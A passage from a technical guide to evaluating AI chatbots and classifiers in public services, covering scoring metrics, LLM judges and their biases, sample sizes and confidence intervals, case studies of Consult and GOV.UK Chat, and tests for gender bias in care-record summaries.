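Accuracy is the share of all responses that the tool labelled correctly, (30 + 140) / 200, or 85 per cent. Precision is the share of the tool's parking labels that were correct, 30 / 50, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of the real parking responses that the tool found, 30 / 40, or 75 per cent. As with the sepsis alerts, a tool that never used the label would still be 80 per cent accurate, but its recall would be zero.

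The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

This average stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a tool can't get a high F1 by labelling everything or almost nothing. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although missed cases and false alarms are rarely equally serious. If staff will read every response the tool picks out, the council should look at recall first.

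### Scoring free text

An answer of several sentences can be partly right and partly wrong, so testers split it into separate claims and check each one. Suppose the reference answer on applying for help with rent has five facts. The chatbot's answer makes four claims, of which three are correct and match facts in the reference. Its correctness (the free-text version of precision) is 3 / 4, or 75 per cent, and its completeness (the free-text version of recall) is 3 / 5, or 60 per cent.

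IMDA notes that a question-answering service may reasonably put correctness ahead of completeness, because users can ask follow-up questions. This reasoning applies less to benefits advice, because a resident who never hears about the one-month deadline won't know to ask about it.

Grounding, also called faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the system's source documents support. In Commey's example, an answer about the side effects of aspirin makes three claims that appear in the source document, then adds that aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks in some patients. The fourth claim is true, but the document does not support it, so the answer scores 75 per cent for grounding. An answer can also be fully grounded but wrong if the web page it relies on is out of date.

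For summaries, IMDA also suggests measuring length, because a tool that copied out the whole document would score perfectly for grounding and completeness.

### Rules, people and LLM judges

Testers can apply these measures with fixed rules, human raters or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another system's outputs). The costs below are rough figures from Commey.

| Scorer | Works well for | Main weakness | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
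|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Multiple-choice answers, formats, required links | Fail correct answers in unexpected wording | About $0.01 |
| Human raters | Specialist, subtle or high-stakes answers | Slow, and raters disagree | Over $1,000 |
| LLM judge | Large volumes of free text with clear criteria | Can make the same mistakes as the system it marks | $10 to $50 |

Most teams need a mixture of scoring methods. The developers of GPT-Legal, which summarises Singapore court judgments, first used rules to count the words and phrases that each summary shared with a reference summary. They then ran an automated check on whether the source judgment supported each sentence. Finally, according to IMDA, people read the summaries to catch subtle errors that the automated scorers might miss.

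### Measuring agreement between raters

If two people mark the same answers differently, a score from either of them means little. The simplest check is the share of cases on which they agree, but two raters who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose that the counts in the parking table came from two members of staff instead of a tool and a person. They agreed on 170 of the 200 responses, or 85 per cent. The first used the parking label for 25 per cent of responses and the second for 20 per cent. If they had applied it at random at those rates, both would have said "yes" 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 per cent of the time and "no" 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 65 per cent, and

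kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Commey reports that people commonly treat a value above 0.6 as substantial agreement, and that a value below 0.4 suggests ambiguous marking criteria. Because their kappa is 0.57, the two members of staff should discuss the 30 responses they disagreed on before they label any more. They may find that one of them counted "nowhere to stop for deliveries" as a parking complaint and the other did not.

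### How far to trust an LLM judge

The best-known evidence for LLM judges is a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's choices between pairs of chatbot answers matched people's preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Commey cautions that this does not show that judges are reliable in every field or at every level of risk. Choosing the better of two chat replies is also easier than spotting a wrong income threshold in a single reply.

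Models have improved greatly since then, and IMDA's January 2026 guide gives GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as examples of models to use as judges. But IMDA still warns that judges can give different verdicts on the same answer and can prefer longer outputs. It says they should supplement expert judgement, especially where the stakes are high.

Length can distort automated scores in other ways. In *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer describes testing a chatbot with an automated scorer, which used a language model to compare each answer with a reference. The team often found that the scorer had failed good answers, seemingly because they were longer or shorter than the reference.

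Judges have other known biases. Many favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second, so testers should run each comparison in both orders. Judges tend to give high scores to a confident tone even when the content is wrong. They also tend to favour text from their own family of models, and using a judge from another developer reduces that risk. GDS seems to take this precaution. Its chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude models, while the code in *GOV.UK Chat Evaluation* can use Amazon's Nova models as judges.

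The only way to know whether a judge works for a task is to compare its verdicts with people's on that task. The council could ask its advisers to mark 100 of the chatbot's answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they find 80 right and 20 wrong, and the judge passes 76 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. The judge agrees with the advisers on 88 answers, but it misses 40 per cent of the wrong answers, which are the ones the council most needs to find. Its overall pass rate is also too high, at 84 per cent compared with the advisers' 80. Statistical methods can correct the overall rate for such errors, but can't identify which answers were wrong.

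The council can then read the answers on which the judge and the advisers disagreed, and rewrite the judge's instructions. A specific instruction such as "Fail the answer if it gives a figure that isn't in the reference" leaves less room for error than "Is this a good answer?" The council should then check the new instructions on fresh answers. It needs to repeat the exercise whenever it changes the judge's model, or scores from before and after the change won't be comparable.

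### Testing the parts as well as the whole

All the scores so far measure only the system's final output. Component tests measure the parts of the system separately, and they matter most for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer.

Suppose a resident asks a council's chatbot how much they can have in savings and still get help with rent. The chatbot retrieves the page on help with council tax, where the limit happens to be the same, so its answer is correct and passes an output test. The next year the council changes the limit for rent but not for council tax, and the unchanged chatbot starts giving the wrong figure. A test of the search step would have found the fault before launch.

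To test retrieval, the team lists the pages that the chatbot should retrieve for each question and compares them with the pages it did retrieve, using precision and recall. IMDA suggests starting with recall, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant text but can't use a page they never receive. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the model may be getting too much irrelevant material or misreading the right page.

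A model can also answer from its training data instead of the documents. GOV.UK Chat's developers instruct the model not to do this, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a description of the system by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but models don't always follow instructions. Commey recommends running the same questions with and without retrieval, since identical answers suggest that the documents are making no difference. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, removes one piece of information at a time and checks whether the model then responds that it doesn't have the answer.

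Component tests can't replace output tests, because parts that work well separately may fail when combined. A team with a tight budget can run output tests on every version and use component tests only to diagnose failures and check a sample of correct answers on high-stakes topics.

### When a better prompt makes the answers worse

Developers often try to improve a system by adding sensible-sounding general rules to the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Commey tested this approach on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following precise instructions on things such as length. Each model did all three under five versions of the prompt, with 30 cases per task.

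Adding general rules to the prompt raised Qwen's passes on data extraction from 4 out of 30 to 22, but cut its passes on questions about documents from 26 to 9. Llama's passes on the document task rose slightly, from 19 to 22, so a developer who had tried the rules only on Llama would not have seen a problem. Another version of the prompt, with guidance written specially to avoid conflict with the task, still reduced Qwen's document passes from 26 to 21.

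The experiment is small, and the models are far weaker than those in most current products. Commey ran each case once, wrote the prompts and the tests, and built many of the cases from templates. Fixed rules scored the document task by looking for citation marks and expected words, so some of the failed answers may have been factually correct. The experiment doesn't show that general rules usually do harm. But the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as luck, and a team that tested only data extraction would have released the new prompt with confidence. Regression tests can catch this kind of failure, because the team reruns its earlier tests on every task after any change, even to a sentence of the prompt.

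### Consult and the problem of a fair comparison

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials edit the list, and Consult then uses language models to label each response with the themes it contains. This is close to what an LLM judge does with marking criteria, so tests of Consult are also fairly recent evidence of how well a model can apply such criteria.

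*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of Consult on a live consultation, the Scottish Government's on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six experts checked Consult's labels and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. The evaluators calculated an F1 score for each response, and the average was 0.76. If Consult chose themes A and B and the expert chose A, B and C, precision was 1, recall was two-thirds and F1 was 0.8.

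The experts also added the label "Other" to 14 per cent of responses. Some of these were mistakes or a way to record general opposition, but others marked themes that were missing from the list. Consult rarely flagged such gaps, and used "Other" 47 times, compared with the experts' 793. A system can apply a list of themes well even when the list is incomplete, so drawing up the list and applying it need separate tests.

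The evaluation in August 2025 was much larger. For the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits and employment support, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed 1,000 responses to each of the 17 questions. Policy experts then commented on the themes, and in the second phase one person reviewed each response. After the consultation closed, reviewers checked another 3,400. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives these results:

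| Comparison | Responses | Identical labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with a reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Consult with a reviewer, after closing | 3,400 | 73% | 0.849 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. The test's design makes that result likely even for a weaker tool, because reviewers saw Consult's labels and changed only the ones they thought wrong. The median review took 19 seconds, and a reviewer who accepted every label counted as agreeing perfectly with Consult.

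Careful reviewers would also agree with Consult more often than with each other. Suppose two people each correct a different fifth of the responses. Each agrees with Consult on 80 per cent of the responses, but they agree with each other on only 60 per cent. The two F1 scores also come from different phases, before and after the experts commented on the themes.

However, reviewers did not simply accept Consult's labels. When two people reviewed a sample from another batch of responses, which the department received through a campaign website, Consult's F1 scores against them were only about 0.46 and 0.42. The two reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later phase with single reviewers, Consult's score on campaign responses rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI treats this as a marked improvement, but new themes or more lenient reviewers could also explain it. The comparison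 would be much fairer if some reviewers labelled a few hundred responses without seeing Consult's choices.

The case for using Consult is stronger for identifying the concerns people raised most often, which is what officials care about most. The reviewers' corrections moved themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. That analysis left out themes found in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, so it gives less assurance about unusual problems raised by small groups.

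### GOV.UK Chat and what 90 per cent means

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service tests its answers for grounding, relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, consistency and the risk of embarrassing or inappropriate content. In automated tests, LLM judges compare each new version's answers with reference answers, while content designers and subject experts read samples of real conversations. The team separately measures how well the system classifies questions and finds the right pages.

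GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. The team's testing evidence includes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

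Assessors marked strictly, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of the question. However, the chatbot answered only 88 per cent of questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent applies to the questions it answered, then about 79 per cent of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Declining to answer is often better than guessing, but impact evaluators will need both the answer rate and the accuracy rate.

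GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and announced it in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the recent pilot. The most popular topics were tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

An outside check suggests that the chatbot does worse than its average on some topics. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tried it on common tax questions, and Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the results. The chatbot gave a full and useful answer on whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. It said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, although such a gift can. It also told someone with a pension of £33,000 that they would not have to repay their winter fuel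 payment, although that depends on their total taxable income.

The third answer went on to suggest checking the income threshold and pointed to the right guidance. A marker who split it into claims might give it a fair score, but a pensioner who read only the first line could still be misled. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* puts accuracy on tax questions below 90 per cent, but notes that its samples were much smaller than the government's. Publishing a separate score for each major topic would show how far the chatbot's performance on tax differs from the average.

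Users' ratings are a poor substitute for such checks. In the first experiment in 2023, nearly 70 per cent of users found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied, even though GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In the later survey of app users, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. The app study analysed only 45 responses, so small differences mean little, but satisfaction had hardly changed while measured accuracy had risen a lot. People who ask a chatbot about tax usually don't know the answer, so a confident wrong answer can seem as useful to them as a correct one.

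## How many tests are enough

Suppose the council tests its chatbot on 50 questions and it gets 45 right, exactly meeting the pass mark of 90 per cent. Another 50 questions of the same kind would probably give a different score, so the council needs to know how far the pass rate across all the questions residents might ask could be from 90 per cent.

### What 50 questions can show

Statisticians answer this with a confidence interval. If the council repeated the test many times with fresh questions and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* questions, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

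(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent.

If the chatbot passes 45 out of 50 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 79 to 96 per cent. It could be failing about one resident in five, or fewer than one in 20.

A perfect score also leaves doubt. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 questions is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

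(1 − *f*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *f* = 5.8 per cent.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. This shortcut, called the rule of three, means that after *n* tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Questions | 95% interval if 90 per cent pass | Failure rate still possible if none fails |
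|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions. The last column matters most for the hard gates, the risks for which IMDA allows no failures. A chatbot that handles 50 messages about self-harm safely passes the gate but could still mishandle one such message in 17.

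The number of questions a team needs depends on how close it expects the score to be to the pass mark. Bellibatlu and colleagues pass a system only if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, a score of 95 out of 100 is inconclusive because the interval starts at 89 per cent, but 190 out of 200 is a pass because the interval starts at 91 per cent. A system whose true rate is only just above 90 per cent would need thousands of questions to pass. For a low-risk tool, a council might reasonably judge by the score itself, provided it also reports the interval.

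A team should fix the number of test questions in advance. If it keeps adding questions until the score reaches the pass mark, the system is more likely to pass by chance.

### Finding a rare failure at least once

Some failures are so serious that a team wants to find even one before release. If a system fails on a share *f* of inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the confidence the team wants, and solving for *n*, gives

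*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate).

| True failure rate | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% | Tests for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

According to a footnote in IMDA's testing guide, detecting a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, but the formula gives about 92,000. A team that ran only 10,000 prompts would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing such a failure, rather than the 0.01 per cent chance the footnote implies.

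IMDA refers readers to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes the Singaporean pilot behind the guide. The figure appears in a guest article in that report by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, and was not a finding of the pilot. Mohiuddin gives no calculation for it. A misplaced decimal point may explain the figure, since 10,000 prompts would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

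Mohiuddin and IMDA both use the number to argue that a team can't find very rare failures just by running more tests, and the correct number strengthens that argument. AI Verify Foundation found that most testers in the pilot used only a few hundred cases. If 300 random cases produce no failures, the true rate could still be 1 per cent. For rarer problems, teams have to search where failures are likely, for example by red teaming. This kind of search can find a fault quickly but can't show how often ordinary users will encounter it.

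One observed failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Mohiuddin suggests reporting results as, for example, one critical failure per 5,000 runs. If testers saw only one failure in 5,000 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 200,000 to one in 900.

### Repeated runs and related questions

All these calculations assume that each test is a fresh, random draw from the inputs the system will receive, but two common practices break that assumption.

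Teams often run each question several times to see how much the answers vary. Ten runs of 50 questions produce 500 scores, but they may be worth far fewer than 500 separate questions. Imagine that the chatbot always gets 45 of the questions right and always gets the other five wrong. Every run then scores 90 per cent, and the nine extra runs have added nothing. At the other extreme, if it has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right on each run, every extra run is as informative as a new question. Most systems fall between the two. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each,

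variance of the score = (variance between questions / *n*) + (variance within questions / (*n* × *k*)).

More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

IMDA recommends calculating confidence intervals across runs and treats narrow ones as a sign of trustworthy performance, but narrow intervals can be misleading. In the first example, the interval across ten runs would have no width, although the true pass rate could be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. IMDA also suggests lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, when results vary a lot. That can make a system more consistent, but it may then repeat the same wrong answers.

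The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical framework for this problem in February 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear whether it is benchmark or generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its uncertainty interval is wider because it allows for the choice of questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy. The council wants to know generalised accuracy, because residents will ask questions that aren't among the 50 in its test.

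NIST also shows how to decide between more runs and more questions. A set of language models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid logic. On the table task, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question but varied more between questions. Extra questions would therefore help most on the table task, while extra runs would help more on the logic task. A team can find out which applies by running a small sample of its questions five or six times each.

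The second practice is writing groups of related questions. If the council writes 50 questions and rewords each one three times, it has 200 questions, but a chatbot that doesn't know a rule will probably fail all four versions. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups.

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 200 questions give only as much information as 80 independent ones. The same adjustment applies to real conversations. People in the second GOV.UK Chat pilot asked roughly four questions each, and one person's questions are likely to be on related topics.

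### Choosing a statistical method

Specialists recommend different ways of handling repeated runs and grouped questions. The simplest is to average each question's scores over its runs, combine those into one average per group if the questions are grouped, and calculate the interval from the averages. NIST accepts this method for generalised accuracy.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the framework for NIST, argue for generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each system. In tests on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. They can also expose faulty questions, such as one that every good system fails. However, they require more assumptions that need checking, for example about how difficulty varies across questions.

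Bayesian versions of these models can produce estimates from fewer than 20 results by combining the results with prior assumptions. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on those assumptions, and a supplier keen to pass could choose ones that favour its system.

For a council with one chatbot and 200 questions, the simple averages are probably enough. Mixed models are more useful to an organisation that compares many systems on the same questions. There is no settled standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft guide to running such tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

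### Humanity's First Exam

An average score also doesn't show whether a system gets the same kind of question right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

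The researchers ran every prompt six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. They then calculated the chance that a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times. For the same five models, that chance averaged 86 per cent and ranged from 81 to 92 per cent.

Some of this fall is expected, because a model is less likely to succeed on all 16 attempts than on one. The 86 per cent is therefore not an accuracy rate and should not be compared with a pass mark of 90. A model with an independent 97.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-attempt score but got all 16 right 92 per cent of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong.

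Repeating one prompt made little difference to the best models. The top five still scored 94 to 98 per cent when they had to answer the same prompt correctly four times. Most of the drop in their scores came when they also had to answer the three close variants correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A team that can run four tests of each topic will therefore often learn more from four wordings than from four runs of one wording, at least with the strongest models. Weaker models were much less consistent between runs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69 per cent of the time on single tries but had only a 53 per cent chance of answering one prompt correctly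 four times in a row.

The results don't give an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail during development. Errors in reading images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models had an 83 to 97 per cent chance of getting all 16 attempts right. People working without tools, with one attempt each, got 91 per cent right on the original prompt in each family.

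Scores depended on settings as well as on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68 per cent on the 16-attempt measure at its highest level of reasoning effort and 35 per cent at a low level. Lowering this setting to save money therefore calls for a regression test.

### Comparing two versions

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The runner-up, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 87 per cent, with a margin of about five. The intervals overlap, but one model may still be better than the other. Both answered the same prompts, so the fair way to compare them is prompt by prompt.

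Suppose the council's old chatbot passes 170 of 200 questions and a new version passes 180 of the same 200. The council can then compare them using only the questions that one version passed and the other failed. If the two versions had answered different sets of questions, the council could not do this, and the interval for the improvement would run from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 11.5.

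If the new version fixed 14 answers and broke four, the improvement is probably real, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. If it fixed 28 and broke 18, the net gain is still ten correct answers, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time. The council should also read the answers that got worse, because one wrong answer about eviction could outweigh several small improvements.

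Some results will change between two runs of the same version. The council can allow for this by running both versions several times and comparing their average scores on each question.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An interval covers the luck of the draw, but it doesn't cover an LLM judge's mistakes. Suppose that a judge passes 98 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones, and that it passes 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers overall. If the true pass rate is *t*, then

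0.90 = 0.98*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.86.

The chatbot seemed to have reached the pass mark of 90, but only about 86 per cent of its answers are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge alongside this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction works badly for a weak judge because the two rates in the denominator are closer together, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies every error.

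The council has to estimate those two rates from answers that its advisers have marked, and this adds uncertainty. Assume that the judge scored 500 answers, and that the advisers had checked it on 50 good answers and 50 bad ones. The approximate intervals are:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 87% to 92% |
| Correction, treating the judge's error rates as exact | 86% | 82% to 91% |
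| Correction, allowing for uncertainty in the error rates | 86% | 78% to 94% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the best estimate of the truth. In this example, most answers are good, so uncertainty about the 98 per cent widens the final interval more than uncertainty about the 40 per cent. Marking extra good answers would therefore narrow the interval more than marking the same number of extra bad ones.

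The advisers' marks may be more useful on their own. About 14 per cent of answers are bad, so the advisers would have to mark about 360 randomly chosen answers to find 50 bad ones. Those marks would give the pass rate to within about 3.6 percentage points. The corrected judge score would have a margin of about six points, even if the council used all 360 marks to measure the judge's errors. The council should report the advisers' score for this version of the chatbot.

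The judge could still save work on later versions, but only if its error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these rates may differ between models, and that corrected scores and their intervals can be unstable when the set of human-marked answers is small. If a new version writes more fluently and the judge passes 60 per cent of its bad answers instead of 40, an observed score of 90 means only 79 per cent of answers are good, but the old correction would give 86. The advisers should therefore mark a fresh sample after any substantial change to the chatbot.

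Audits of a judge need to cover the answers it passed as well as those it failed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google model marked the answers, and Kelly and colleagues had an Anthropic model check the failures. The Anthropic model rated about 3 per cent of the answers marked wrong as potentially correct or defensible. This suggests that the judge failed few answers unfairly, but checking only the failures can't find wrong answers that it passed.

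A weak judge also makes rare failures harder to find. With a judge that makes no mistakes, a team needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers. If the judge misses 40 per cent of bad answers, the team needs about 5,000. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers, it would flag about 100 good answers and three real failures in those 5,000 tests, and somebody would have to read all the flagged answers to find the real failures.

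## Testing for bias between groups

An average score can hide poor results for a minority of users. Suppose the council's chatbot answers 93 per cent of questions correctly for fluent English speakers and 60 per cent for everyone else. If one resident in ten is not a fluent English speaker, the overall score is still about 90 per cent.

Teams test for bias between groups in two ways. In a parity test, they run the system on cases from different groups and compare its decisions or errors. In a perturbation test, they change one attribute of an input, such as the person's gender, and check whether the output changes. A system can pass either test and fail the other.

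### Parity tests

Imagine that the council uses a system to flag applications for help with rent that may contain serious errors, so that staff can check them. The team chooses the groups to compare and takes a sample of applications from each. Staff work out which applications really contain serious errors, without seeing the system's output. The team then runs the system and calculates these measures for each group:

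| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of all applications that the system flags |
| False positive rate | The share of sound applications that it flags |
| False negative rate | The share of applications with serious errors that it misses |
| Calibration by group | Whether a risk score means the same in each group: of the applications that score 30 per cent, about 30 per cent should contain errors |

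If a system gives only a yes or a no, the nearest thing to calibration is precision, the share of flags that are correct.

These measures conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applications with serious errors. In the invented figures below, each group has 1,000 applicants. Group A's results stay fixed, and the other columns show three ways the system could treat group B.

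| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% | 12% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
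| Precision | 67% | 47% | 67% | 38% |

If error rates are equal, sound applications from both groups are equally likely to be checked, but more than half of the flags in group B are mistakes. If precision is equal, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a sound application from group A is more than twice as likely to be checked as one from group B. If selection rates are equal, it is because the council checks 150 sound applications from group B.

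Some algebra shows that better tuning can't remove the conflict. Call the base rate *b*. The system correctly flags a share *b* × (1 − false negative rate) of the whole group and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × false positive rate. Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags a sound application or never finds an error. When base rates differ, equal error rates also produce unequal selection rates, unless the system does no better than chance.

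The team therefore has to choose a measure and justify it, preferably in the same plan as its pass marks. The choice should depend on the harm that errors could cause. Where a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, wrongful flags matter most. For a sepsis alert, where a flag leads to treatment, the team should compare false negative rates first. Calibration matters most when staff act on how high or low the score is.

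Parity tests also depend on the reference answers. If staff have been quicker to find fault with one group's applications, a system that copies their decisions will appear accurate for that group. And if staff investigate only the flagged cases, nobody knows how many errors the system missed, so the team needs to check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, the team copies an input and changes only one attribute, so that "I'm a single mother with two children" becomes "I'm a single father with two children". Someone checks that the rest of the text still makes sense and that the rules entitle both people to the same answer. The team runs both versions several times, because answers vary even when the input is the same, and compares the answers using criteria it set beforehand. The test needs no data on the real users' gender, and a consistent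 difference can't be due to men and women having different needs.

A test that changes only a person's nationality or sex and compares the outputs misses any bias that enters through other information. If a system never receives an applicant's nationality, changing it can't affect the output, but the system may still treat foreign applicants worse because of their housing history or the number of addresses they have had. Two matching answers can also both be wrong. A health chatbot might give men and women the same poor advice about a condition that mostly affects women.

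### Gender in summaries of care records

Care services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarise long case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries change with the person's gender. The London School of Economics study used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs in one London borough.

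Rickman removed texts that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Meta's Llama 3 model then tidied each remaining text and wrote a copy with the other gender. Rickman kept only the 617 pairs with matching numbers of sentences and words, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, and Google's Gemma and Llama 3 itself, both from 2024.

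Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Gemma showed the most, and used about 5 per cent more physical-health terms and 8 per cent more mental-health terms for men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for invented diagnoses and found 18 in about 1.6 million checks, so the differences came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's health problems.

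The typical difference was much smaller than that pair suggests. Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times in more than 7,000 summaries, 18 of those times for men. The study analysed only the text of the summaries and did not test their effect on care. Rickman argues that social workers who read milder descriptions may give women less care, and doubts that an in-person assessment would fully correct this.

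Bias can also affect the measuring tools. Rickman tried three automated measures of how positive a text sounds, and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently. The correlation between the remaining two was only 0.09, so the word counts are more informative. A team that uses an LLM judge to compare summaries should first check that the judge gives the same score to two texts that differ only in the gender of the person described.

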